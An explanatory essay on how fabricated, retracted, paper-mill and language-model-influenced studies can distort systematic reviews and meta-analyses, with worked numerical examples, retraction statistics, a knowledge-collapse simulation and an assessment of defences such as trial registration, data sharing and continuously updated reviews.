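Suppose 15 hospitals have each tested whether a drug lowers blood pressure. A separate team then does a systematic review. It decides in advance which studies qualify, searches several databases, screens what it finds and extracts the results. If the studies are similar enough, the team pools them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) lists appraising the certainty of the pooled answer as the last step.

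Many reviewers do this with GRADE, a system with four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from observational studies usually at "low". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are poorly designed, disagree with one another, are imprecise, don't quite address the question, or seem to be a selective sample of all the studies done. A panel of specialists then weighs the drug's benefits against its harms and costs, and writes a guideline. Clinicians use such summaries because single studies are often inconclusive or contradict one another, as Marshall explains in *Practice guidelines, systematic reviews and meta-analyses*.

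Machine learning has weaker filters than medicine. It has no guideline panels, engineers adopt methods straight from preprints, and language models wrote about a fifth of the peer reviews for one leading conference. When computer scientists do write systematic reviews, bad papers get into them too. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that about 30% of the retracted papers in its sample had been cited in at least one systematic review. But engineers can often test a published method within days, so they depend much less on pooled evidence than doctors, who can't learn from a few patients whether a drug prevents strokes.

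### Five fabricated studies

An invented example shows how little it can take to distort a meta-analysis. Ten sound studies of a useless drug report effects that average zero, each with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.1. Someone then publishes five fabricated studies that look equally precise and report an effect of 0.3. Because all 15 have the same standard error, the pooled effect is their plain average:

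$$\frac{10 \times 0 + 5 \times 0.3}{15} = 0.1, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.026$$

The result is 3.9 standard errors from zero. If the drug did nothing and none of the studies were fabricated, chance would produce a result that extreme about once in 10,000 times. Three fabricated studies would have been enough to pass the usual significance threshold of about two standard errors.

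| Fabricated studies added to the ten sound ones | Pooled effect | Distance from zero, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3.9 |

With 100 sound studies instead of ten, the same five fabricated studies would produce an effect of only 0.014, or 1.5 standard errors. Fabricated studies, like a writer's essays, have the most influence on subjects few other people have written about.

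A careful reviewer would notice that five studies disagree with the other ten. If the sound studies scatter as much as their standard errors imply, chance would not explain about 64% of the variation among all 15. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, raises the standard error to 0.043. The drug still appears to work, because the estimated effect is 2.3 standard errors from zero, but the disagreement gives the reviewer a reason to lower the certainty rating.

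### A hundred papers with a shared error

Papers can also mislead when nobody has fabricated anything. Pooling works because honest studies err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel. If *N* equally precise papers have errors with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, together they carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent papers. For 100 papers and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about five. Another 900 papers of the same kind would raise the number only from 4.8 to 4.98, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. Ten independent studies would be worth more than any number of these.

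Averaging the papers can't remove the part of their error that they all share. If each paper has a standard error of 0.1, a reviewer who assumes the papers are independent will calculate a pooled standard error of 0.01, when the true figure is 0.046. For a drug that does nothing, that reviewer would find a "significant" effect about two-thirds of the time instead of 5%. The papers also agree with one another slightly more than independent papers would, so the usual check for disagreement won't reveal the problem.

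If researchers rely on the same language model, their errors could become correlated. Suppose that 100 teams study coffee and heart disease, and all follow the same model's advice to adjust for blood pressure. If coffee harms the heart by raising blood pressure, this adjustment hides part of the harm, and all 100 teams underestimate it. Their mistakes would have varied more if each team had chosen its own method. The same could happen with rules for excluding patients or filling in missing data.

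Nobody has measured how strongly models correlate the errors of research papers, and the 0.2 is invented. Essays provide indirect evidence. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models from three companies revise students' essays about self-driving cars, all three shifted the meaning in a common direction, while the students' own revisions shifted it in many directions. Using models from different companies may therefore not make researchers' errors independent. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of a model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But these essay questions had no correct answer, so the results show shared tendencies rather than shared errors.

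A detector might not reveal the problem either. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that a person may write every word of an article whose substance came from a chatbot. It adds that the same thing happens without AI when writers all rely on Google's top results. Correlated research also predates AI. Papers based on the same public dataset, such as NHANES, share its participants and therefore its sampling errors. The template papers described by the GRADE Working Group may also share analytical shortcuts.

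### What has reached reviews and guidelines so far

The best-known warning is a 2025 comment in *Nature* by Sam Reynolds and colleagues, summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* They fear that machine-written fraudulent papers will create a "poisoned literature" that overwhelms evidence synthesis, the methodical pooling of studies. Another Cambridge summary gives some of their reasons: reviewers already struggle to keep up with legitimate papers, retractions are rising steeply, and most reviews that cite a retracted paper remain uncorrected a year after someone notifies the authors. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but the comment doesn't measure how many machine-written papers have entered reviews.

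The best data on how bad studies spread come from research on retracted trials. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. They recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. This is evidence about how errors spread, whatever their source, because the study doesn't examine whether models wrote any of the trials.

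| What changed when the team removed the retracted trials | Share of affected meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Whether the effect was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |
| The direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |

Retracted trials made up 16.7% of the typical affected meta-analysis and at least a third of each one in the top quarter. The invented example, with five fabricated studies out of 15, is therefore at the high end of the normal range. Small meta-analyses changed most easily, as in the example.

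Not all of these changes show that false data had misled the reviewers. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can make its result lose significance, and the team did not remove sound trials for comparison. The direction of the effect changed almost as often in meta-analyses where trials had been retracted for other reasons (8.0%) as in those where the retracted trials had data problems (8.5%). Much of the change may therefore come from having less data.

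The study's average of about three contaminated reviews per retracted trial covers only the 312 trials that entered a meta-analysis, and excludes the three-quarters of retracted trials that never did.

Removing the retracted trials substantially changed a conclusion in 68 of the reviews, and 157 guideline documents drew on those reviews. A guideline can cite a review without using the affected conclusion. For example, in one review of drugs for nausea after surgery, an apparent difference between two drugs disappeared without the retracted trials, but the guideline that cited the review had not used that result. Xu and colleagues did not count how many recommendations would have changed.

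Clinical guidelines also cite papers produced by fraud for profit. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers whose authors claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a scheme for selling authorship. The papers began to appear in 2019, well before ChatGPT, and are often cited in clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents. According to *Beyond Retractions* (2026), the network's authors cited one another and credited a fake funder.

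Nobody appears to have documented a case of machine-written papers changing the result of a meta-analysis or a guideline recommendation. This is only weak reassurance, because authors rarely disclose their use of models and such effects take years to find. In Xu and colleagues' sample, half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication. But the surplus papers from open health datasets are mostly observational studies, which guideline panels usually give less weight than trials.

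### When cheap summaries narrow what people know

A profession could also lose knowledge if its members stop looking beyond the common view, even if they believe nothing false. Peterson (2024) uses a simulation in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* to examine when this would happen.

The simulation represents everything worth knowing about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In medicine, the middle might be a disease's usual symptoms and the tails its rare forms. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for a sample that AI draws only from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, *q*, which Peterson compares with the true curve, *p*, by the Hellinger distance:

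$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2 dx}$$

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. People earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth, so they have a reason to seek out rare knowledge when the public lacks it. However, they can't see the reward in advance and have to estimate it from earlier rounds.

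Public knowledge ends up 0.09 from the truth if AI samples cost as much as the others, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper. The paper says the distance at the 50% discount is 3.2 times the distance at no discount, but by its own numbers it is about 4.4 times.

Whether knowledge narrows depends on price, how quickly people notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, and how much the AI leaves out. People who notice quickly can make up for a moderate discount. In the default setting, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the curve. If it omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations, knowledge narrows very little.

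The loss grows over time only if generations turn over. In the default version of the model, a new generation arrives every ten rounds, assumes that existing public knowledge is the whole subject, and searches only within it. Without turnover, the tails still become thinner, but the damage does not build up.

Peterson also tested how narrow real models' answers were by asking four of them which philosophers had written about human well-being. Across all versions of the question, they mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and Avicenna, one of the most important Islamic philosophers, 83 times. When the question named a particular region, such as the Islamic world, the answers became much more varied. Evenness, which is 1 when every answer is equally common, rose from about 0.55 to 0.86. The models could evidently give the rarer answers but seldom did unless the question named a region. These models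 are old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

The simulation is a metaphor, as Peterson acknowledges, and some of its assumptions fit medicine badly. It gives every sample equal weight in public knowledge, whereas a systematic review searches for obscure studies and weighs them by quality. It also assumes that AI can only repeat ideas near the middle of the distribution. But the AI Scientist, a system mentioned in the Cambridge summary, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop in 2025.

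It may also be too optimistic to assume, as the simulation does, that people are rewarded for bringing public knowledge closer to the truth. Many researchers are promoted for the number of papers they publish. In *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a Taiwanese news report, 康 (2026) writes that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, blames this pressure to publish for the flood of mediocre AI-generated research. If he is right, researchers have less reason to seek rare knowledge than people in the simulation do.

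Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopt language models cite a wider range of work, which counts against Peterson's prediction, although the rise in citations of books was not statistically significant in one of their three archives. Other evidence supports the prediction. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that found models favour highly cited work even more than human authors do. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI use raised individual scientists' output and citations but reduced the range of topics that science as a whole covered.

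These findings can all be true, because each person's reading can widen while the field's narrows. Suppose ten researchers each read five different papers, 50 in total. If a model then recommends the same ten papers to everyone and they read only those, each researcher reads twice as many papers as before, but the group reads only ten in total. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the average author's references, which would not reveal this narrowing.

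### When models read the literature for practitioners

Peterson's generations could be human, or they could be rounds in which models summarise text that earlier models wrote. Such a loop would start when a model summarises research for a doctor, who repeats the summary in a patient leaflet, a web page or the introduction to a paper. Later models would then learn from those texts or retrieve them.

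Models already help with several steps of systematic reviews. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI-assisted screening finds between 87.8% and 95.8% of the relevant studies, so at worst it misses about one in eight. Models are less reliable at extracting data and sometimes invent numbers. If many review teams use the same tool, they may miss the same studies, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

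The missing studies are unlikely to be a random selection. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had five AI tools search for the 102 articles in an existing review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. They advise researchers to check whether older articles or some publishers' journals are missing from a tool's results. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, warns that a review can drift towards English-only evidence without the team noticing, and that models drop qualifications and smooth over contradictions.

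Readers may not notice these faults. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-written abstracts persuaded acute-care doctors to say they would act on fabricated findings. The trial tested single abstracts, and hospital doctors can also consult guidelines and colleagues, but it suggests what could happen if they used a chatbot's summary instead.

A hoax shows how part of the loop can work. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers published information about an invented disease called bixonimania, and chatbots began to describe it as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* adds that three researchers in India then cited the fake preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. The false claim had entered the medical literature and could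 have reached a training corpus from there. But the three researchers may have found the preprints without a chatbot's help, and one citation does not amount to a change in medical opinion.

The loop does more damage when each summary is based on an earlier summary than when each is based on the original trial. Suppose every summary drops one in ten of the caveats in its source. After ten rounds of summarizing the previous summary, only 35% of the original caveats are left, whereas a summary based on the original trial always keeps 90%. The original trials stay in archives, much as old human text stays in a training corpus, so models and reviewers can return to them.

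The loop could also reduce the supply of new evidence. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic argument that a doctor who works through a hard case learns something about the patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge, for instance by telling colleagues. If a model supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well, but the profession may learn nothing. The model's answers then get worse as shared knowledge declines. This happens only if doctors reduce their effort, which professional duty, curiosity or an employer's rules may prevent.

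### Testing the defences

Defences against fabricated studies often fail against shared errors, and some would also shut out honest researchers.

Trial registration requires a team to record its plan publicly before it starts. Of the retracted trials from 2011 or later in Xu and colleagues' sample, only 26% were registered. At that rate, a rule against unregistered trials would leave about one of the five fabricated studies in the example, and the false effect would disappear. But the rule would also remove sound studies, since it would exclude many older trials and trials by small teams that did not know they had to register. If half of the ten sound studies were unregistered and two of the fabricated ones were registered, the pooled effect would be 0.086, or 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the drug would still appear to work. Registration also does not protect against a shared error,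 since 100 teams can all register the same flawed analysis.

Data sharing lets other people look for copied patient records or impossible values. If reviewers identified all five fabrications this way, the pooled effect would return to zero. A promise to share is not enough, because 35% of the retracted trials from 2011 or later had a statement that their data were available. Models may also make convincing false data easier to produce. Data sharing is more useful than registration against errors that studies have in common. In the coffee example, another team could repeat the analysis without adjusting for blood pressure, if it did not ask the same model what to do. A strict rule requiring data sharing would exclude hospitals that can't legally release patients' records, and studies of diseases so rare that a record identifies the patient.

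A list of trusted journals would work only if the fabricated studies appeared mainly in journals left off the list. Even Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous reviews, produced 17% of the meta-analyses with retracted trials. A list also does nothing about shared errors, since good journals would publish many of the papers containing them. It would exclude new and regional journals, including many that don't publish in English. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a similar problem if editors can no longer judge a paper by its prose and rely instead on the reputation of its authors and their universities. That would hurt the researchers who gain most from help with English.

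Some publishers have made rules about particular kinds of study instead. According to 康, Frontiers requires authors who analyse only public data to add a new experiment or data from their own institution. In one year it rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES. The rule makes template papers much harder to produce and brings in data that other teams don't have, which also helps reduce correlated errors. But it excludes researchers who have no laboratory or patients of their own and may only be able to do research with free public data.

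Reynolds and colleagues propose continuously updated reviews: a network of databases that would screen new studies, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results under human supervision. One of them describes in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* how the group is building such databases, so they are advocating their own approach. The proposal addresses a real failure. Of the reviews that Xu and colleagues examined, 38% appeared after at least one of the trials they used had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews corrected themselves after a retraction.

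In the example with five fabricated studies, such a database would correct the pooled effect as soon as someone exposed the fraud. It can't speed up retractions, and publishers are often slow. At the time of the *Lancet* audit of invented references, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Reviewers therefore also need to check trials that no journal has retracted. Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance* provides questions for this, such as whether the team could plausibly have recruited so many patients and whether text or tables duplicate another paper's.

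Continuous updating could make a shared error worse. If the 100 correlated papers grew to 1,000, the standard error reported in the database would fall from 0.01 to 0.003, while the true standard error would stay at about 0.045. Continuous updating might also serve some groups badly, since automatic screening may miss studies in other languages and nobody may pay to maintain a database on a neglected disease.

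Reviewers could better guard against shared errors by finding out what the papers have in common. Under *ARISMA*, review teams should record the model, its version, the prompt and the main settings. If researchers recorded the same details for primary studies, reviewers could group papers that used the same data and the same model's advice, and give each group roughly the weight of a few independent studies. This would penalise careful researchers who rely on public data and a widely used model, because their papers would count for little even when their analysis was right.
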